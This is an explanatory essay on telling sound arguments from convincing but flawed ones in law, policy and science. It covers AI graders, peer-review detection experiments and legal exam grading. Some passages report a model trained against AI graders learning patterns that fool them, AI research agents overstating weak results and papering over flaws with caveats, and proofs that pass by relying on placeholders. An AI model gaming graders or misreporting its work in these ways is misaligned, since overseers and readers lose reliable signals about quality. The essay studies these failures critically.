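# Telling sound arguments from convincing but flawed ones in law, policy and science

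## What is a convincing but invalid argument?

In an argument, someone offers statements, called premises, as reasons to accept another statement, called the conclusion. A convincing but invalid argument is one that readers accept although its premises do not establish its conclusion. Lawyers, policy analysts and scientists produce such arguments, usually unintentionally, and judges, officials and journal referees have to catch them by reading. Mathematicians and programmers have an easier task because a computer can check much of their work. Language models now grade written arguments too, and developers use the grades to train other models, so grading mistakes can affect what those models learn to write.

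### Validity, soundness, cogency and persuasiveness

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with this argument: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. The premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true too, so the argument is valid but unsound.

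Another example in the same entry has a less obvious flaw. Every pope lives at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives there, so he is a pope. All three statements were true during his papacy, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because people who are not popes also live at the Vatican. The same reasoning would prove that the Earth is a basketball, because all basketballs are round and so is the Earth. A reader who already knows the conclusion is true can easily miss the bad step. Finding the flaw refutes only the argument, and the conclusion may still be true, as it was here.

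Strict validity is too demanding a standard for most real arguments. A prosecutor may have a witness who claims the defendant fired, a ballistics report tracing the bullet to the defendant's gun, and an email from the defendant threatening the victim. All of this could be true of an innocent person, so the case is invalid by the logician's definition, but a court might still reasonably convict on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, which discusses a case of this kind, describes a looser standard that goes back to a 1977 textbook by Johnson and Blair. By that standard, an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable (true, or at least reasonable to believe), relevant (they lend the conclusion some support) and sufficient (they lend it enough). Outside mathematics, people nearly always use "sound" to mean cogent and "invalid" to mean not cogent.

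Persuasiveness is different because it depends on the audience. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 collections of arguments that people or programs had labelled for quality. It separates logical cogency from rhetorical effectiveness, which covers clear style, suitable tone, good ordering, the author's credibility and emotional appeal. A text can have all of these rhetorical qualities even if its premises are not enough to support its conclusion.

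Research on "convincing" arguments often measures only how the audience responds. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) took political debates from a defunct website and counted the side the site's voters preferred as the more convincing one. GPT-4, a model from 2023, picked that side 60.5% of the time, about as often as a single voter agreed with the rest. The score measures how well a model predicts votes, and it would be the same if the winning debaters had reasoned badly throughout.

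A judge who could not be persuaded by any argument would be useless. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI models as legal decision tools, holds that a decision-maker should be open to compelling legal arguments without being overly impressionable. The problem arises when an argument is more persuasive than its evidence warrants, which is how some informal logicians define a fallacy.

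### What an automatic checker settles

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a formal language with a small checking program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules. Fluent writing doesn't help an invalid proof pass. Programmers have a weaker check, the test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

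Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to check the statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the kernel checks proofs and not statements, so a flawless proof may establish something other than what its author meant to claim. A definition may differ from the intended one, or the conditions of a theorem may be impossible to meet, in which case the theorem is true but applies to nothing. A cruder failure is a proof that compiles but relies on a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled, model-written proofs for this reason. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a successful check establishes the encoded proposition relative to the kernel, definitions, imported results and axioms. Lean still greatly reduces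 a reader's work, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

Arguments in law, policy analysis and science writing can depend on unstated premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses an example from a New Hampshire dog-fighting case, in which a Humane Society co-ordinator supported a prison sentence because the usual minor penalties would not deter enough. The argument needs two premises that the co-ordinator did not state: that penalties ought to deter, and that prison would deter better. Someone who thinks punishment should aim at restitution will reject the first premise, and no program can determine who is right. Readers must first notice that the premise is there, and they may reconstruct it differently.

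Ambiguous wording can also make an invalid argument convincing. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" can mean that they are visiting some dignitaries or that they are the visitors, and an inference that holds on one reading may fail on the other. Statutes and contracts contain many such phrases, and lawyers argue over them. Scientific papers have firmer data, but their claims are often inferences to the best explanation of that data, which depend on what other explanations the author considered.

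Finally, more than one conclusion may be defensible. Romberg and colleagues hold that argument quality has no unequivocal ground truth, and they note that people who label arguments generally reach only moderate agreement. Their view seems right for a question such as whether a criminal sentence is too harsh, but it is much less plausible for a brief that cites a case for the opposite of its holding. They grant that not all disagreement among labellers comes from subjectivity, and the errors that matter most to a court or a council tend to be ones a careful reader could demonstrate to the author.

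### The night-bus memo

In an invented example of such errors, a city adds night buses, and assaults fall from 200 to 164, a drop of 18%. An analyst writes a memo to the council crediting the buses with 36 fewer assaults. At a cost of $50,000 per assault, the analyst values the benefit at $1.8 million. To support the claim that night buses reduce assaults, the analyst cites a real published study on a different subject.

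Over the same period, assaults fell by 17% in comparable cities that added no buses. At that rate, this city's assaults would have fallen from 200 to 166 without any change in the timetable. The evidence therefore supports crediting the added buses with preventing only about 2 assaults, a benefit worth $100,000, and the memo overstates that benefit by a factor of 18.

The cited study does not support the claim, so the premise fails the relevance condition for a cogent argument. An official who looks up the reference will find it in a genuine journal and will discover the mismatch only by reading the study.

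The missing comparison weakens the argument more. We would expect assaults to fall after the buses arrived if the buses worked, but also if assaults were falling everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts 232 kinds of fallacy into a taxonomy, in which the memo's mistake would come under "questionable cause", a kind of insufficient evidence. Only 24 of the 232 are formal, meaning that the logical pattern alone is at fault. The other 208 depend on content, which is one reason a program that inspects only form will be of little use in evaluating a memo.

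An argument can also draw an overconfident conclusion from correct arithmetic. Multiplying 36 by $50,000 gives exactly $1.8 million, but the total is uncertain because the 36 is uncertain.

Whether the memo's argument is invalid, or valid but unsound, depends on how the reader fills in its unstated step. As written, the conclusion does not follow. A charitable reader could add the premise that assaults would have stayed at 200 without the buses. It would then follow from the drop that the buses prevented 36 assaults, but the comparison cities make the added premise hard to believe. The argument fails either way, and two graders could describe the same fault in different words.

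The corrected figure is also uncertain. A difference of 2 assaults could be due to chance, and no comparison city is exactly like this one. The buses may even have prevented 36 assaults, if this city was heading for a bad year, but the memo gives no reason to think so. The correction is also not a reason to cancel the service, which might be worth its cost for getting night workers home.

### AI graders and reinforcement learning

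Such a memo may go to an AI grader, a language model that receives a text with instructions and returns a score or a verdict. Developers can also use these verdicts in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more likely. A proof checker can supply the reward for a formal proof, but for a policy memo developers often use an AI grader. The grader may score the answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, or choose the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how that choice becomes a training signal. A grader that overlooks missing comparisons would reward the $1.8 million memo at least as highly as an honest one, and the model would learn from that reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in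 Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, discovered patterns that fooled much stronger AI graders once it had trained for long enough.

### How to measure a grader

The most direct test is to give graders texts with known errors, often planted by the experimenter. The detection rate is the share of those errors that a grader finds. A grader who finds only the missing comparison among the night-bus memo's three errors has a detection rate of one in three. A false approval is accepting work that is wrong. A false alarm is objecting to something that is right, such as the memo's multiplication. These figures need to be read together, because a grader who rejects everything never approves bad work but doesn't help anyone tell it from good work.

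Often nobody knows the right answers, and researchers measure how far graders agree with each other instead. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that the graders could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

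A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or about 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

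The same raw figure can correspond to a much lower kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 AI graders with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers and found that raw agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of roughly 0.48. Part of that gap may arise because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people had called a tie.

When graders give scores rather than verdicts, the usual measures of agreement are correlation and intraclass correlation. Suppose one grader gives three memos 9, 7 and 5 points, and a harsher colleague gives them 7, 5 and 3. Their ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, because the scores rise and fall together. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe the intraclass correlation as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. The version that measures consistency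 is also 1 because it ignores the difference in harshness, which the version for absolute agreement includes. The variance between memos is 4 and the difference in harshness adds 2, so the absolute agreement version is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If the pass mark is 6, the middle memo passes with one grader and fails with the other.

All these measures can be high while the graders are wrong. For example, two graders might judge ten memos, of which five are cogent and five lack the same comparison as the night-bus memo. Both graders accept all five cogent memos, reject the same flawed one and accept the other four. They agree on all ten verdicts, so their kappa is 1, but their detection rate is only one in five and both have falsely approved four memos. A single grader can also be consistent and still wrong. Norman and colleagues found two AI graders that returned nearly the same verdicts on every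 run while clearly favouring whichever answer was in a particular position.

Real AI graders often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent voters. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under a standard formula that discounts correlated votes, the nine models therefore provide as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones.

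Better models may not avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues tested newer models and found that using different developers hardly helped. Three leading models from three companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Some of that overlap may come from wrong labels in the answer key, which would make accurate graders look mistaken together. Hossain and colleagues advise testing graders on a small set of trusted examples before counting their votes. Such a test would also expose the two memo graders with the perfect kappa.

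## How many errors do scientific referees catch?

Referees, also called peer reviewers, are researchers who read a submitted paper and advise the editor on whether to publish it. Since the 1990s, medical editors have tested their referees by planting errors in papers. The referees usually found a third of the serious errors or fewer.

### What reviewers found

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes one of the largest tests, which took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers took three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. They sent the papers to reviewers several months apart and told the reviewers they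 were taking part in a study.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report results for 607 reviewers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. They found only about one of the five minor errors per paper, according to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*.

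Schroter and colleagues thought the papers were so poor that reviewers should recommend rejection. For the second paper, 24% of the reviewers who had received no training recommended something milder than rejection. Some of them may have asked for major revisions, so this is not a false approval rate, but an editor reading their reports would have thought the paper could be fixed.

An earlier *BMJ* experiment had a similar result. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper the journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. None found more than five, according to HowStuffWorks, and 16% found none.

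For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fake paper about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who reported back, 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Those reviewers accepted an invalid argument, even if the rest of their review was right.

Some errors were much easier to catch than others. In all three papers that Schroter and colleagues sent out, the error reviewers most often caught was biased randomisation. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Reviewers did particularly badly on errors about the study's context. Biased randomisation is a standard topic in courses on clinical trials, and a reviewer can find it in one passage of the methods section. To notice an unsupported conclusion,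 a reviewer has to compare it with the tables earlier in the paper. That may be why so many missed unsupported conclusions, though none of these experiments tested the explanation.

### The direction of the result

Reviewers also find fewer errors when a paper reports a positive result. Science News' *Journal bias* describes an experiment by Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, and his team. They wrote two versions of a paper about an invented trial in which every patient received an antibiotic before joint or spine surgery and half also received antibiotics for another 24 hours. One version reported an advantage for one of the treatments, and the other reported no clear difference. The rest of the text was the same, including five planted errors.

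The team sent the paper to reviewers for two orthopaedic journals in 2008 and 2009, and 210 of them returned reports. On average, the reviewers found 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one, or 17% and 8% of the total. These rates may be so low because the team had made the errors subtle. Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the no-difference version, but the difference was statistically significant at only one of the journals.

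A journal might have reasons to prefer positive results, for example if they are more likely to change what doctors do. Leopold had tried to rule this out by choosing a question on which surgeons disagreed, so that either answer would matter to patients. Such a preference also could not justify the reviewers' scores for the methods section, which was identical in both versions but received 8.24 in the positive paper and 7.53 in the other.

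We cannot tell from the experiment whether a welcome result made reviewers relax or a disappointing one made them search harder for flaws. Either way, they checked the reasoning more or less closely depending on the result. Povl Riis, a former editor of a Danish medical journal, told Science News about an older experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers read the same paper in English or in their own language. They rated the English version as stronger and missed more of its planted errors.

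### Training, blinding and signing

Schroter and colleagues ran their trial mainly to find out whether training helps reviewers. After the first paper, they invited one group to a full-day workshop, posted a self-study package to another and gave a third no training. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the self-study group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months later, the averages were 3.18, 3.37 and 2.71. The gap had shrunk, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance. Over 80% of those who took the training had expected it to improve their reviews.

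Training also made reviewers more willing to reject papers. That was an improvement for papers this bad, but the trial included no good ones, so we don't know whether trained reviewers would have rejected more of those too.

Cochrane's later review of ten trials, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, reports that reviewers caught 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers and fit the results for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, so they are not a second confirmation.

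Many journals hide authors' names from reviewers, a practice called blinding, and some ask reviewers to sign their reports. Godlee and her colleagues tried both, separately and together. Reviewers in the different groups caught an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses out of eight, with no significant differences between groups. Blinded reviewers were, if anything, less likely to recommend rejecting the paper. In another trial from 1998, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans concluded that blinding made no difference to review quality that an editor would care about. An older trial at a different journal, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), had found a modest benefit, with blinded reviews averaging 3.5 for quality on a five-point scale and the others 3.1.

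*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the randomised trials on all these remedies. Blinding and training had no clear effect, and telling reviewers that others would learn their names improved their reports slightly. Adding a reviewer to check the statistics helped most. It raised the quality of the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations, which would move an average paper above roughly 72% of those reviewed as usual. However, that estimate rests on 105 papers at one Spanish journal. Most of the trials also used rating scales to measure the quality of reports or papers, and a courteous, detailed report can score well and still miss the main flaw.

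### What a checklist changes

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested COBPeer, an online checklist for reviewers, on 119 reports of randomised trials. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never refereed such a trial, trained them online and gave each of them one paper.

Eight of the checklist's nine items come from CONSORT, a widely used guideline on what a trial report must contain, such as how the researchers randomised patients and what harms occurred. For the ninth, the reviewer compares the main outcome in the paper with the one the researchers had registered. Without this check, researchers who measure many outcomes can present whichever came out well as the main one.

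Chauvin and colleagues compared the juniors' answers with the reports that the journals' own reviewers had written on the same papers. Pairs of experienced reviewers of medical evidence supplied the correct answers, judging 421 of the 1,071 items inadequate and the other 650 adequate.

| | Faults found (of 421) | False alarms (of 650) | Share of objections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors using COBPeer | 352 (84%) | 241 (37%) | 59% |
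| The journals' usual reviewers | 80 (19%) | 131 (20%) | 38% |

The juniors found 272 more faults and raised 110 more false alarms. That is probably a good tradeoff for an editor who can check each objection quickly, but a worse one for authors who have to answer them all.

The bottom row is more troubling, because the usual reviewers were right in only 38% of their objections. Someone who objected to items at random would have been right about 39% of the time, since 39% of all the items were faulty. This comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because the experts counted an omission only if it would seriously hinder a later review of the evidence. A reviewer who asked for a smaller but useful detail would therefore register as a false alarm. The usual reviewers also had the whole paper to assess, and nobody had asked them to go through these nine items.

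The false alarms came mostly from certain items. COBPeer breaks an item into several points and treats the whole item as incomplete if a single point is missing. On the reporting of harms, the juniors caught 97% of the inadequate papers but passed only 8% of the adequate ones, so they objected to nearly every paper. On whether the authors had registered the trial, which is nearly a yes-or-no fact, they caught 89% of the inadequate papers and passed 95% of the adequate ones. They also spotted 61% of the switched outcomes, compared with 11% for the usual reviewers.

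Other trials of checklists were less encouraging. Bruce and colleagues found no clear improvement in the final papers when reviewers used one, and Cochrane reports that emails reminding reviewers to check certain items made almost no difference. The juniors may have done better because checking was their only job.

COBPeer also tests something narrower than soundness, because authors can report all nine items in full and still draw a conclusion their results don't support.

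### Do these experiments underrate peer review?

An editor normally reads more than one report, so a single reviewer's detection rate understates the share of errors reported to the editor. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of catching any given error, together they would catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of errors.

But errors are not equally visible. Suppose that each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching any given error in one half and no chance of catching those in the other half. Each reviewer still catches 30% on average, but three reviewers together would catch 94% of the visible half, which is 47% of the total, and no number of extra reviewers would get them past 50%. The COBPeer comparison suggests that pooling can achieve even less. Chauvin and colleagues counted a fault as found by the usual process if any reviewer had raised it. Papers had 2.5 reviewers on average,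 and together the reviewers still found only 19% of the faults.

Whole panels also disagree. The AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. These results don't show which committee was right, and some of the disagreement will have been about the papers' importance rather than their correctness.

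A second doubt is that planted errors may be cruder or more obscure than the ones researchers really make. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015) by using a published report of a heart trial that already contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that could not both be true. The trial report gave one figure as 18.1% of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. It also gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7. Software can now catch some errors of this kind.

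Cole and colleagues asked 260 readers to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers missed 95.3% of them. Most readers (62%) found none, and 82% missed even the most noticeable one. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale from 1 to 4.

These rates are lower than those for planted errors, but the two are only loosely comparable. Half of the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent 20 minutes on the task. Those who had published research and spent at least that long found 11.5%. The errors had also survived refereeing and a later statistical re-review, so they were probably harder to spot than most. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that reviewers would do well with naturally occurring errors.

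Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, raised a better objection. She had reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, apparently the one from 1998, without knowing that it was an experiment. She told the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three and offered to look more closely if they wanted more, but they never asked. She would score three out of eight on a count of errors, although her verdict was right and the editors had all they needed to reject the paper.

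Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped in this way. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. Baxt and colleagues saw the same pattern in the migraine trial. Stopping early lowers the error counts of reviewers who correctly recommended rejection, but editors should worry about the reviewers who did not recommend it.

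Knowing they were in an experiment might have changed how hard reviewers worked. Godlee's team left one group unaware of the study and combined its results with those of a similar group that knew. Together, reviewers in these two groups found an average of 1.9 weaknesses, about the same as the other reviewers.

Nearly all of these tests used medical trials, so the exact rates may not apply to other fields. A favourable report from one referee is probably weak evidence that a paper's reasoning is sound. An unfavourable report that names a specific flaw is more useful, because the editor can check it.

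### Referees in 2026

Researchers now submit far more papers than they did when most of these experiments took place. Many researchers first post their work on arXiv, a free online archive where volunteer moderators screen papers but do not referee them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools, which make some parts of research faster and easier.

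On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that the pace of published science will now depend on how much time volunteers have. Her second point is fair, but someone has to read the papers, and arXiv has not found a faster way to do it. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, describes a wider debate about how to protect the scientific literature, which the cap has intensified. At best, a cap reduces the number of papers without separating the sound ones from the rest.

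Kirgis and colleagues write that the growth of AI conferences has already made it harder to match papers with qualified reviewers. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. Submitting many papers also makes it more likely that a flawed one will be accepted by chance. If referees wrongly accepted one flawed paper in ten, a developer who submitted 20 flawed papers written by AI would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and could announce it without mentioning the rejections.

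To test AI-written research more strictly, Kirgis and colleagues chose two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, a model that can run experiments and write code by itself. The agent, built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

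The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. One complaint was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly left the research unchanged and added caveats to their findings, which can make a paper sound more careful without strengthening its argument.

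The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. The study also covered only two papers, and developers have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with a model from OpenAI and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers and newer models, but each test needs experts who already know the question and can spend days on the review.

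## How well do legal experts agree on a good argument?

Experienced lawyers often judge the same legal reasoning differently. Two lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts and both argue well, so people who grade legal arguments have to judge the reasoning rather than the result. They often have no list of errors to check for, unlike the editors who planted errors in medical papers to test referees.

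### Defensible answers and follow-on errors

Germany has unusually detailed rules on grading legal arguments, because exam candidates there can challenge their grades in court. A candidate reads a description of events and writes an opinion on the legal claims that arise from them. Examiners grade it from 0 to 18, and 4 is a pass. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews the case law and research on grading such answers. Under two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court, an examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. A defensible solution with weak arguments can still earn fewer points than a stronger one.

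The courts fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong, but they mostly let the examiner judge how persuasive or well structured an answer is.

Another rule covers follow-on errors, which are steps that are wrong only because of an earlier mistake in the same answer. The examiner decides how heavily to weigh the earlier mistake, but may not count it again in the steps that depend on it.

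In an invented case, a shop emails a customer that it has 20 bicycles at €300 each. She replies that she will take them all. The shop then refuses to deliver, and she buys the same bicycles elsewhere for €400 each. In the examiner's model solution, the email is an offer, her reply creates a contract, and the shop owes her the extra €100 per bicycle, or €2,000 in total. The contract part of the answer is worth four points and the damages part six.

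Anna argues that the email was only an invitation to order, like a price list. In her view, the customer's reply was the offer and the shop never accepted it, so the shop owes nothing. This argument is defensible, so the examiner must not mark it wrong. Damages don't arise under her argument, so she should not lose points for leaving them out.

Ben also concludes that there was no contract, but his reason is that a sale of bicycles must be on paper. German law has no such requirement, so he loses points on the contract. His conclusion that the shop owes nothing is a follow-on error, since it would be correct if there were no contract.

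Some exams also tell candidates to discuss the later questions in case the examiner disagrees with them about an earlier one. Suppose Ben does this and awards the customer €8,000, forgetting that she would have had to pay the shop €6,000 anyway. He loses points for this separately because it is a new mistake.

Anna and Ben reach the same result, which differs from the model solution. A grader who compared only results would treat them alike, although only Anna has a good argument. Goethe University Frankfurt warns its law graders against this in a guide, explaining that a model solution often contains only one possible path and that any well-reasoned solution can in principle earn a good grade.

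Even a careful examiner has to decide how to total Anna's score. If the examiner grades her out of ten, she can get at most four points, which punishes her for a lawful answer. If the examiner grades her out of four instead, she can get full marks for less work than her classmates did. Nagl, who discusses a similar example, thinks the examiner needs a rule for this.

German law also lets examiners set their own standards, as long as each applies the same standard to every exam paper. A harsh examiner and a lenient one can both be following the rules, so not all of the disagreement in the studies below is error.

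### How far apart graders are

In Klein and Hart's *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), contracts professors at 16 US law schools put the same one-hour question in their final exams. Each professor sent in five answers, and all the professors graded the full set of 80 on a five-point scale. The reliability of a single professor's grades, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.58, while the reliability of the professors' average grade was 0.96.

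Both figures describe the same grades. If one grader has reliability r, and graders' errors are independent, the average of k graders has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With the 17 professors that Nagl counts, this is 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58), or 0.96. Klein and Hart say the professors agreed highly, whereas Nagl cites the 0.58 as a sign of how much experts disagree. The first reading suits a student's average over many courses, which smooths out most of the noise, and the second suits a single failed exam, which only one professor judged.

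Averaging also doesn't remove biases that all the graders share. In Klein and Hart's data, the average grade correlated 0.56 with the length of the answer and 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. Two laymen also graded the papers, and their average grades correlated 0.63 with the professors' average. A single professor's grades should correlate about 0.76 (the square root of 0.58) with the average of a large panel. So the laymen came fairly close to matching a single professor's agreement with the average, presumably by noticing things that have little to do with contract law.

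In *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) found that high scorers concentrated on major issues, argued both sides while pushing for one conclusion, and used legal jargon. Poor handwriting and composition errors went with low grades. Some of these features are part of a good legal argument. Even length and jargon may be partly legitimate, since a longer answer may cover more issues and a technical term may be the most exact one available, but handwriting can't be defended this way. Nagl also cites German studies in which state exam grades differed by gender and by the origin of the candidate's name.

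More recent German studies show how much a grade can depend on the grader. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note*, Hufeld had 23 people grade 15 beginners' exam scripts, and each script received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a model solution but no scheme for allotting points. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale, and Hufeld estimates that only 42% of grades would fall within one point of the script's average.

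The gap of 6.47 points is between the highest and lowest of 15 or 16 grades, so it overstates how much two graders typically disagree. If the grades for a script follow a bell curve, a gap of that size implies a standard deviation of about 1.85 points, and two graders chosen at random would differ by about 2.1 points on average. Whether a script with an average grade of 5 passes would then depend partly on who grades it.

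In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected three blind reviews of each of 45 case solutions, some written by people, some by people working with AI and some by AI alone. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.63, slightly above the 0.58 of the American professors. But the highest and lowest of the three grades were 5.2 points apart on average, which implies that two graders typically differed by about 3.5 points, more than in Hufeld's experiment. Reliability can be respectable despite such gaps because it compares disagreement between graders with differences between solutions, and a mix of student and AI work probably varied a lot in quality.

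The BenGER reviewers shared a rubric, but its ten criteria were general, such as correctness of the result and use of the facts. A marking scheme written for the particular exam may do more to help graders agree. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues compared grading with and without such a scheme on a mock exam in public law in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (2025). According to Nagl's summary, grades were spread over 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it, a reduction of 44%. Strecker and colleagues conclude that grading with a scheme is more objective.

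Grading with a scheme is at least more uniform. But a scheme built on the model solution to the bicycle case could lead every grader to mark Anna down, and the spread of grades would still shrink. Nagl favours schemes that give credit for arguments and include separate paths for alternative solutions, but nobody can list every defensible path in advance.

A Thai study that Nagl includes suggests that examiners agree much more when they have explicit guidance. Three examiners graded the same bar exam essays, and their agreement was 0.36 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. When the regulation didn't cover a point, one examiner could adopt a minority reading that was as defensible as the others'.

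Experts still disagree somewhat when applying written criteria, even very specific ones. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for realistic questions in law and finance. Other experts reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. But when two experts applied the criteria to answers on 101 tasks, their kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.59. The 93.9% is not corrected for chance, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but it seems easier for experts to agree that an answer should explain a risk than to agree on whether it has done so.

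### JudgmentBench

Lawyers who struggle to score an argument might do better at choosing the stronger of two. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and outlining a reply brief, resembled the daily work of large firms. They came from a collection by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI.

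To get answers whose order of quality they already knew, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 answers for each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same ones.

For each task, a lawyer saw three answers, one from each level. On half of the tasks, the lawyers scored the answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, and on the other half they compared the answers two at a time. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

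Yang and colleagues then combined the lawyers' judgments on each task into a ranking of the three levels and measured its rank correlation with the intended order. A correlation of 1 means the ranking matched the intended order exactly, and −1 means the ranking was the exact reverse.

| | Comparing pairs | Scoring by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
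| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
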